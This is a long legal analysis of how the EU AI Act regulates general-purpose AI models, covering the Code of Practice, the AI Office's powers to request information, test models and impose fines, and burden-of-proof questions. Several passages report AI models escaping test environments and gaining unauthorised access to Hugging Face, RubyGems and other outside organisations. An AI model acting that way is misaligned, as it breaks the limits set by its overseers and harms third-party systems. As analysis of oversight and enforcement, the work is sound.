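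Before a rejection, the provider receives a draft of the decision, may comment on it and may see its file. The final decision must give reasons. An acceptance is provisional, since the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

Providers benefit over time in one respect. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, which it can do without a new law. More models will therefore exceed the threshold without being among the best, and the arguments that the Act treats as exceptional could become routine.

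When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it must justify the designation itself, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the Commission's FAQ on AI agents. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose model was classified because it met the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected.

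### Three ways to demonstrate compliance

A provider can demonstrate that it meets Articles 53 and 55 by following a harmonised standard, by following a code of practice, or by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The legal weight differs:

| Route | Legal effect | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers | That it followed the standard |
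| Code of Practice | No presumption, but a recognised way to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists | That it does what the Code requires |
| Alternative adequate means | None until the Commission has assessed them | What its measures are and why they meet each duty |

Only a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity, and no provider of a general-purpose model can rely on one yet. The one AI standard that the Commission has cited, EN 18286, covers quality systems for providers of high-risk AI, not the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

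Signing the Code gives a company predictability, but not the legal protection of a standard. The Commission calls the Code a "straightforward way" of demonstrating compliance and promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. It may also treat the commitments a company has carried out as a reason for a lower fine. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to presume that a company following the Code is compliant. Nothing in Article 53 or 55 rules out a finding of breach against a company that had kept every commitment, though such a finding would be awkward for the Commission, which assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025 together with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.

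On the third route, the provider must work out for itself what Article 55 requires, describe its measures and persuade the Commission that they suffice. In practice, it will probably still have to argue about the Code. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that in its first information requests the AI Office assumed that providers had either signed the Code or were complying with its three chapters some other way. If the Office reads the third route that way, it is using a voluntary document to judge companies that refused to sign it.

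### The Safety and Security chapter as a form of proof

Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, while its safety and security chapter concerns Article 55 and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter specifies the documents these providers should produce and the decisions they should make to assess and mitigate risks.

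The provider begins with a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the provider defines risk tiers by what a model can do, states the safeguards each tier requires, and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable. The provider must then apply these criteria to the model, with a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

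For cyberattacks, the developer in the example might set its top tier at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its tests consist of 50 simulated networks, and it decides that a model reaches the tier if it breaks into 20 of them. It also sets a safety margin of 5 networks, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. The Code does not specify either number. The model breaks into 12 networks. Adding the margin gives 17, which is below the tier, so the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

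Before release, the provider writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for releasing the model, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. In the rules for models, this report is the closest equivalent to the Ghent company's technical file, because its purpose is to justify a conclusion. The Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on sale, but doesn't have to approve it.

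The Code also requires the provider to bring in independent outside evaluators. It allows exceptions, for instance if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal, because the Commission concedes in the guidelines that the field of outside evaluators "is still developing" and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. It plans to take this into account in enforcement.

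Providers must also show who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers, covers the commitment to divide this responsibility into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must describe this division in their frameworks and give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Office can then ask who accepted the risk and whether anyone had the job of questioning that decision.

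After release, the provider has to reassess the risks when something goes wrong. The commitments listed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) include adding new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out which safeguards they could require, possibly including cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Here too, the company currently makes the first choice about which safeguards to use.

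### Who signed, and what the others must show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had all signed the Code when the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. None of the large Chinese developers was on that list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

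A company that signs the Code but leaves out a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties in that chapter. xAI left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it meets those rules.

Companies that don't adhere to the Code at all must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and how these ensure compliance, for example by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. Meta, which rejected the Code, could go through it measure by measure and say what it does instead. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work.

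A company that signs the Code may still not follow it. In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work matched the Code. According to Soares, the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service.

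### When the company writes both the criteria and the evidence

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the developer judges its own model. In the example of the 50 networks, the developer chose the networks, the pass mark and the margin, ran the tests and then decided that the result was acceptable. A competitor might set the tier at 10 break-ins, under which the same model would need stronger safeguards, and both companies could still file orderly reports. A company months behind its rivals has a strong reason to find its own model acceptable. It can do so without lying, by testing slightly less hard, because weaker tests will reveal fewer dangerous abilities.

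The high-risk rules have the same flaw, but it should shrink as standards become available. A wrong decision about a general-purpose model also does more harm. If the Ghent company sets its fairness limit badly, some applicants unfairly miss out on a job. A developer that misjudges its model's ability to attack networks may cause damage in many countries before any authority has read the report.

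The best reply is that a regulator would know less than the developer, which has the training records, the results of every internal test, and staff who have worked with the model for months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) suggests that the EU can take about three months just to get access to a model. If the Office had to write the tests itself, it would be testing for last year's dangers, and if it had to prove every danger before a company needed to act, many models would be released with no assessment.

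I find this reply convincing on the evidence and much less so on the criteria.

Only the developer knows enough to produce the evidence, but legislators do not need that knowledge to decide how much danger the public should accept, and they already set such limits for toys and medicines. The AI Office has one advantage in setting limits, because it receives every signatory's framework and can see that one company's limit is 20 break-ins and another's is 10. It could press the laxer company to justify the difference, and later argue for a common limit in a standard. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

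### Military use, research and models that stay inside the company

The Act exempts a system only while it is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army builds a commercial language model into a targeting system, the system is exempt, but the model's developer still has its ordinary duties for the model it sells to everyone else. A system built for the army and later sold to the police would come under the Act.

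The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used only for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market.

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the duties begin with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, long before any sale. The two could both hold if the duties cover the development of a model that ends up on the market, while a model that never leaves the laboratory remains research. But during training, only the company knows which kind it is building, and its plans may change.

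This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, by OpenAI's account, a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents raise the same question of coverage.

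Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, defines internal deployment in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. It worries most about companies that use such models to do AI research. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would cover internally deployed models, and tests them against the research exemptions and the requirement that a model be on the market.

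The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is "essential" to what the company supplies to others, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' complaints behind the scenes easily qualifies. A model that writes the training code for the company's next product might qualify, though the company would argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves.

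The other argument is that the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI releases one version and keeps a stronger version from the same run for its researchers, the stronger version is part of a model already on the market, so the duties to assess and reduce risk apply to it too. This argument doesn't cover a model from a separate run that the company never releases.

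The Act's character as product law weighs against both arguments. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model, because the Act relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market. No court has decided the question. If the Act covers only models placed on the market, a developer owes the AI Office no notification, framework or report for a model from a separate training run that it keeps to itself, however capable the model is.

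## What can the AI Office demand, inspect and test?

The developer behind the Ghent company's ranking tool had set itself a limit: its model could break into at most 20 of 50 simulated networks. The model broke into 12, or 17 with the safety margin, and the developer released it. Suppose an official at the AI Office reads this in the developer's Model Report and doubts the result, because a rival's model with similar benchmark scores broke into 26 networks on a comparable test.

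What the AI Office can demand, inspect and test depends mainly on Articles 88 to 94 of the Act. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* points out that the Commission has to wait until August 2027 to use these powers on models that were on the market before August 2025. The Act assigns some powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office, but it defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

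### Dialogue first, then a formal request

The official would probably start by talking to the developer. On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only where these are not sufficient. It has held such talks with providers since August 2025, when it could not yet compel them to do anything.

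The Act has its own version, the structured dialogue, which the Office may hold before it requests information, requests access to a model or requires a company to act. The Office can skip the dialogue in all three cases, and Article 101 sets no fine for a company that declines the invitation.

Under Article 91, as given on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can formally demand the documentation that the provider already had to write under Articles 53 and 55, plus any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies. In the example, the official might ask for the records of all 50 attempts, the time the model had for each network, and whether the testers used a version that refuses to carry out attacks. The last answer matters most, because if the model declined 20 of the 50 tasks, the score of 12 partly reflects its refusals rather than its ability.

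When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. It does not have to allege a breach, so it can send the same request to every provider, including those it has no complaint about. A provider's lawyers may write the answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is misleading. The EU's right against self-incrimination determines whether a provider can refuse a question because a truthful answer would admit a breach.

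The Office also needs to hear about problems that providers don't report. Under Article 89, a company that builds on a model, like the one in Ghent, can complain to the Office about the model's provider. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Office, can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model and can ask the Commission to request information on the panel's behalf. According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

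### When the Office may test a model

If the records leave the official in doubt, she can propose that the Office run its own tests. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this in two situations, and in both the Office must first consult the AI Board.

In the first case, the Office wants to know whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must request documents first. In the second, it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU from one of the most advanced models. It doesn't need to request documents first, and although the Act mentions the panel's alerts in particular, it doesn't require one. The Office could use either route for the developer's model, which is well above the compute threshold, but only the first for an ordinary general-purpose model.

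The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the programming interface that paying customers use. The Act left the scope of the "further" means to a second, more technical law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

The implementing regulation lists several kinds of access, and each one lets an evaluator find out something that the others may not:

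| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Test what customers get, with the provider's filters in place |
| Internal access | Test versions that only staff use, perhaps without those filters |
| Source code | Check how the safeguards work and whether they match the documentation |
| Model weights | Retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, and see what it can then do |
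| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider protects the model against theft |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Follow and alter what happens inside the system while it works on a task |

Evaluators may get as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by limiting evaluators to one question a minute.

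In the example, staff-level access could decide whether the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Suppose the Office's evaluators repeat the test with the version that the developer's engineers use, which does not refuse requests, and give it a day per network instead of two hours. If it breaks into 24 networks, it exceeds the developer's limit even without the margin, and the developer's own framework then requires stronger safeguards.

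The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's testing, but only as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A developer that could watch the tests would learn what the Office suspects, and might train the next version on the tasks it will be tested on. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so outsiders could be handling one of the company's most valuable files for hours or days while part of its intrusion detection is off.

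### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can pick them from a list compiled after an open call, through EU procurement procedures, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider, and any contracts with one going back at least 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they see confidential.

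Past contracts with developers are a factor to weigh but do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would probably leave too few people, since developers are the obvious customers for this kind of testing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin. The Office thus has a choice between experts who know the developers well from working for them and independent experts with less practice.

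### Required measures and binding commitments

Under Article 93, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to do three things where this is "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which obliges providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU;
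- restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Oddly, the text requires more groundwork for a modest fix, such as a filter on attack code, than for taking a model off the market. The first item leaves out Article 55, which covers the most advanced models, so the Commission must normally evaluate such a model before it can require better safeguards. The text sets no such precondition for the third and most drastic measure, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence before a recall, because the measure has to be necessary.

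The 24 recorded break-ins give the Commission grounds for concern. The developer might offer to add monitoring for suspicious accounts and to give the cyberattack features only to customers it has checked. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settling often suits both sides, because the company avoids a fine and the Commission gets results years before a court would rule. But nobody then decides whether the developer's limit of 20 was defensible, so the next developer has no precedent to work from.

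### Fines for models

Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The same cap applies whether a provider breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, fails to carry out a required measure, or refuses access to its model. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

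Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignored requests and refused access at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such lower tier. Article 99 does have one, for companies that mislead the authorities about AI systems, which may be where the figure came from. The difference is large enough to affect behaviour. A developer with a turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €120 million for hiding evidence, the same maximum as for the breach that the evidence would have exposed. Under a 1 percent ceiling, the maximum for hiding it would be €40 million, so the developer might find it less expensive to withhold the evidence.

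This article makes no exception for small providers. The Ghent company can be fined at most €240,000 over its ranking tool, but if it sold a general-purpose model, the maximum would be €15 million, nearly twice its annual sales. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would be very unlikely to fine the company that much.

The Commission can fine a provider without first going through dialogue, evaluation or required measures. For example, a provider that files no technical documentation has broken Article 53, and the missing documents are enough to prove it. When the Commission sets the fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

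Article 101, however, does not give the Commission the power to impose "periodic penalty payments" on model providers. These are daily fines that accumulate until a company obeys, and the article mentions them only in the sentence on how to calculate amounts. A developer could therefore pay the fine and still refuse to open its model.

### Interim measures and the right to answer

An ordinary case would take many months, so the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, up to keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence points at first sight to a breach (a *prima facie* finding).

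Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider gets at least 21 days, can ask for more time, and may write up to 50 pages, not counting attached evidence. After the findings arrive, the provider can also see the file. Its own staff get the documents that the findings refer to, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can read the whole file without redactions, and they may not tell the provider what the hidden parts contain. No one on the provider's side can see the Commission's internal documents.

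A limitation period gives the Commission five years to act on a breach, counted from the day it happens or, if it continues, the day it ends. Any investigative step restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless the case is in court. If a provider gives a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032. A further request about the matter in February 2030 would extend that to February 2035, and later steps could extend it to March 2037.

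### What CCIA Europe wanted changed

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, sent a reply. Its members have an interest in weaker powers, but its objections were specific enough to check against the final text.

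| Subject | Draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's testing | Provider may have to disable and remove them | No such power | Provider may have to disable them, as far as the evaluation needs it |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal way to do so | A right to object on objective grounds | Provider may send reasoned observations |
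| Experts' data security | Commission takes it into account | A strict requirement, which the Commission verifies | Commission takes it into account and assesses it |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Delete, or add a hearing and a "direct and immediate" risk | Allowed, without either addition |
| Length of the written reply | 50 pages | Longer on reasoned request | 50 pages |

The Commission gave way on details but kept its main powers. Providers' new right to comment on experts is weak, since the Commission only has grounds to end an appointment if the provider's comments "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert is unsuitable. The complaint about the page limit seems minor, since 50 pages at the permitted 4,700 characters each hold more than 30,000 words.

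On access, CCIA Europe argued that the draft went beyond Article 92, and that the AI Office should normally test through the API and use deeper access only as a last resort. But Article 92 doesn't rank the methods, and it explicitly names source code. API tests would also have missed the problem in the example, where only the staff version showed what the model could do. The association's concern about logs is stronger. It pointed out that Article 55 itself requires providers to protect the most advanced models against attack, and proposed a controlled test environment that would keep the logs while hiding the tests. The final wording leaves room for that solution, because the Commission may require providers to disable logs only where the evaluation needs it.

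The strongest legal objection concerns interim measures. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the law it implements but cannot add new powers to it. CCIA Europe notes that neither the AI Act nor the EU's general market surveillance law lets the Commission take interim measures against models, only against AI systems. The Commission relies on passages of the Act that let it set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A power to stop a model's release before any proceedings have begun seems to go beyond such arrangements.

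The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so the interim order only lets it use an existing power faster. It could add that Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the market surveillance law, including a hearing before a measure is taken. But that law makes an exception for urgent cases, which are the cases interim orders are meant for.

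Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the offences that lead to a fine, so the Commission would have to fine the company for the underlying breach. The first developer to receive such an order will probably challenge it in court. As CCIA Europe points out, an order would also achieve little for a model whose weights are already public, because thousands of people may have copies.

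### Inspection powers over AI systems

The AI Office has different and in some ways stronger powers over the AI systems that the July 2026 amendment put in its charge, such as chatbots that run on their provider's own model. The new Articles 75a to 75d set out these powers (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database).

During an inspection under Article 75a, the Office's officials may enter a company's business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as necessary. If the company obstructs them, the member state must help, using the police if needed. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check only that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Office's file, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Only the Court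 of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

The Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve documents. A company does not have to answer a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. The Office can compel a reply by issuing a formal decision.

Commitments can also become binding here, under Article 75b. Under Article 75c, the Office can fine companies up to the ceilings in Article 99 and impose daily penalties, which the Act does not provide for models. The sentence setting the maximum daily penalty is awkwardly worded, but its most natural reading is 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €550,000 per day of delay for the developer with €4 billion in annual turnover. The Office can also charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of supervising it. Article 75d protects the company's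 right to see the file and requires the Office to publish its decisions, including the penalties.

A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules cannot act alone, but it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must say within four months whether it will step in.

These rules and the rules on models both apply to a product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI provides the system and the model. The Office could inspect OpenAI's premises to investigate the chatbot, but has no equivalent power to investigate the model inside it. It can use what it collects under Article 75a "only for the purpose of this Regulation". That might include a case about the model, which falls under the same regulation, but no court has considered the question.

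Geography limits the inspections more than any of these rules do, because the power covers only premises "located in the Union". The leading American developers train their models mostly in the United States, so officials inspecting a European sales office may find contracts and marketing plans but not the training records.

The procedures for these powers are not yet final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that the Commission opened for comment from 12 October to 9 November 2026 and planned to adopt before the end of the year. The draft closely follows the rules for models. As in those rules, only a company's outside advisers would see the full file, and any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to ten years. For now the Office has limited use for these powers, because the rules for high-risk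 systems do not apply yet.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, who describes the letters from the recipients' side, the Office expected companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests and said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

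The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the rules on AI systems, that phrase means a request that a company may leave unanswered. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests, so a provider that ignored the letter because of its title would have taken a considerable risk.

By then the Commission had a more pressing reason to ask questions, because an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, in addition to the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. On 9 October the German news agency dpa-AFX reported, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about such attacks. Virkkunen spoke about the demands at a summit in Dublin that month. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes her as saying that the requests covered security, external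 evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to its spokesperson, whose account Uuk relays from the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

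Other details come only from the press. Euronews reported that the Office had turned to formal requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal probes of both companies that month. Stanciuc (2026) repeats that report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* and gives the Commission's position that it is still "currently assessing" the replies.

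Some headlines had called the matter an investigation since October, including that of Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It was one in the everyday sense, but as of 6 December the Commission had announced no investigation in the legal sense, neither proceedings that could lead to a fine nor an evaluation of a model under Article 92. The assessment of the replies matters because the Office may test a model for compliance only if the written answers are insufficient.

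The Commission can fine a developer without waiting for such a test. It is far easier to prove that OpenAI failed to report the RubyGems incident than to prove that a model is dangerous. The date of the incident may help OpenAI, because the duty to report already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Hugging Face case is harder, because it depends on whether the Act covers models still in testing.

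### Staff, and how much rests on companies' word

The Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for every company that received a letter in August, and they also have to design tests, run them and keep up with the field. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Supervision includes lawyers and case handlers as well as testers, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still wide.

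The July amendment adds a paragraph to Article 64 that provides for "adequate resources" for the Office. It sets neither a sum nor a headcount, leaving both to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The amendment also gave the Office a large new field of work in AI systems, so extra staff may go there first. Mätzler reports one useful addition, a lead scientific adviser who supports the testing of models.

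In November 2026, three organisations (Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA) wrote an open letter to the EU's heads of government, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and to use every enforcement step up to fines and removal from the market.

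One can defend relying on declarations by comparing it with income tax. Most people declare their own income, the tax office audits a few of them, and the fear of an audit keeps the rest fairly honest. With a 3 percent ceiling on fines for misleading answers and a whistleblower channel, the AI Office could aim for the same effect without testing every model.

A tax office can check a return against figures from employers and banks, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider of the model, not the cloud company that rented out the chips or the firm that sold them. Suppose a developer reports that its last run took 9.3 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 1.5 × 10^25. Testing the finished model won't reveal how long the training took, and the invoices and computer logs that would are in the developer's own files. The Commission can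 demand those files only if it already has some reason to look at the company, and the false report gives it no reason.

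## Is this a reversed burden of proof in law?

Whether the AI Act reverses the burden of proof depends on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which can happen even if the Commission gets every file it asks for. The answer differs from one decision to the next. A provider that wants something from the Commission, such as release from the extra duties for the most advanced models, loses if the evidence is inconclusive. So does a regulator that wants to fine a provider. A regulator that wants to order a safeguard also has to make the case for it, but it needs to show much less than a breach or a proven danger.

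EU competition law has a clause that requires the authority to prove an infringement. The AI Act has no such general clause, so the answers below come from the wording of individual articles.

| Decision | What the text requires | Who loses if the evidence is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model above 10^25 operations from the extra duties (Article 52) | The provider demonstrates that the model poses no systemic risk | The provider |
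| Accepting "alternative adequate means" of compliance (Articles 53 and 55) | The provider demonstrates them | Probably the provider |
| National finding that a high-risk system does not conform (Article 79) | The authority finds that the system breaks a requirement | The authority, unless the provider's file is itself deficient |
| Required safeguards after an evaluation (Article 93) | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | The Commission, though well-founded doubt can be enough for it |
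| Interim measures against a model | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a breach at first sight | The Commission, though first-sight evidence is enough for it |
| Fine for a model provider (Article 101) | The Commission finds an intentional or negligent breach | The Commission |

### A missing assessment and an inconclusive test

Suppose a developer in Lyon has a yearly turnover of €1 billion and a model that took 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over the threshold for systemic risk. It has not signed the Code of Practice. Its own risk assessment covers cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but contains nothing on biological weapons. (The company and its figures are invented.)

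The AI Office decides to test the model itself. Its evaluators give 60 volunteers with biology degrees a planning exercise on a harmless organism. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. Eleven of the 30 volunteers with the model complete the exercise, compared with 8 of the 30 without it. A difference of three people could easily be luck. The result is consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that doubles the success rate.

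The Commission could fine the developer up to €30 million for never assessing whether its model poses a biological risk, even if later tests showed that the model was harmless. Article 55 of the Act makes assessing systemic risks a separate duty, recital 110 names biological risks, and the developer's report proves that it did not assess them. The Commission could not fine the developer for failing to reduce a biological risk without first showing that the model poses one.

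If a test for a danger were inconclusive, and the European Commission had opened proceedings only over that danger, it would have to close them. But its implementing regulation lets it reopen a closed case if the risks change significantly or if the provider's information was incomplete, so an inconclusive test doesn't clear the developer for good.

The answer is less clear for required safeguards. The Commission can require them only if it has a serious and substantiated concern, and help with biological weapons is plainly serious. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002), the court now called the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it made bacteria in people resistant. The court held that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof but cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk.

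By that measure, 11 against 8 is weak evidence on its own. It would look stronger alongside a clear result from a similar model, or if the Office repeated the exercise with 300 volunteers. The developer would struggle to challenge the result because it has no biological tests of its own. Its failure to produce evidence weakens its position here too, although the Commission still has to make the case.

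To impose interim measures, such as a temporary stop on sales, the Commission must point to a breach at first sight and an urgent risk of serious damage. A missing assessment would meet the first condition, since anyone who opens the report can see the gap. It would be weak support for the second, because the report on a harmless model could have the same gap as the report on a dangerous one.

### The presumption of systemic risk and the TikTok case

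When the Lyon developer notified the Commission, it argued that its model would lag too far behind the leading ones to pose a systemic risk. The Commission rejected this argument before the Office had tested anything, because the developer's forecasts did not settle the question. The extra duties therefore still applied.

That outcome has a close precedent. Article 52 takes much of its wording from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under both laws, a company that passes a numerical threshold may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that, exceptionally, it should not be classified that way.

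ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption in 2023. According to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the company was worth more than the threshold of €75 billion, and TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. ByteDance did not dispute the figures. The Court of Justice of the European Union's notice *Hearing* (2026) reports its argument that TikTok had not yet reached the entrenched and durable position that the law requires. The Commission found that ByteDance's arguments did not "manifestly" call the presumption into question and designated it a gatekeeper about two months after its notification, without a fuller investigation.

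The General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge, holding that a company has to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. ByteDance appealed, and its lawyers told the Court of Justice that this standard would make a rebuttal excessively difficult for any company, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the judges to dismiss the appeal. Such opinions don't bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Schrepel (2026) analysed this one in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

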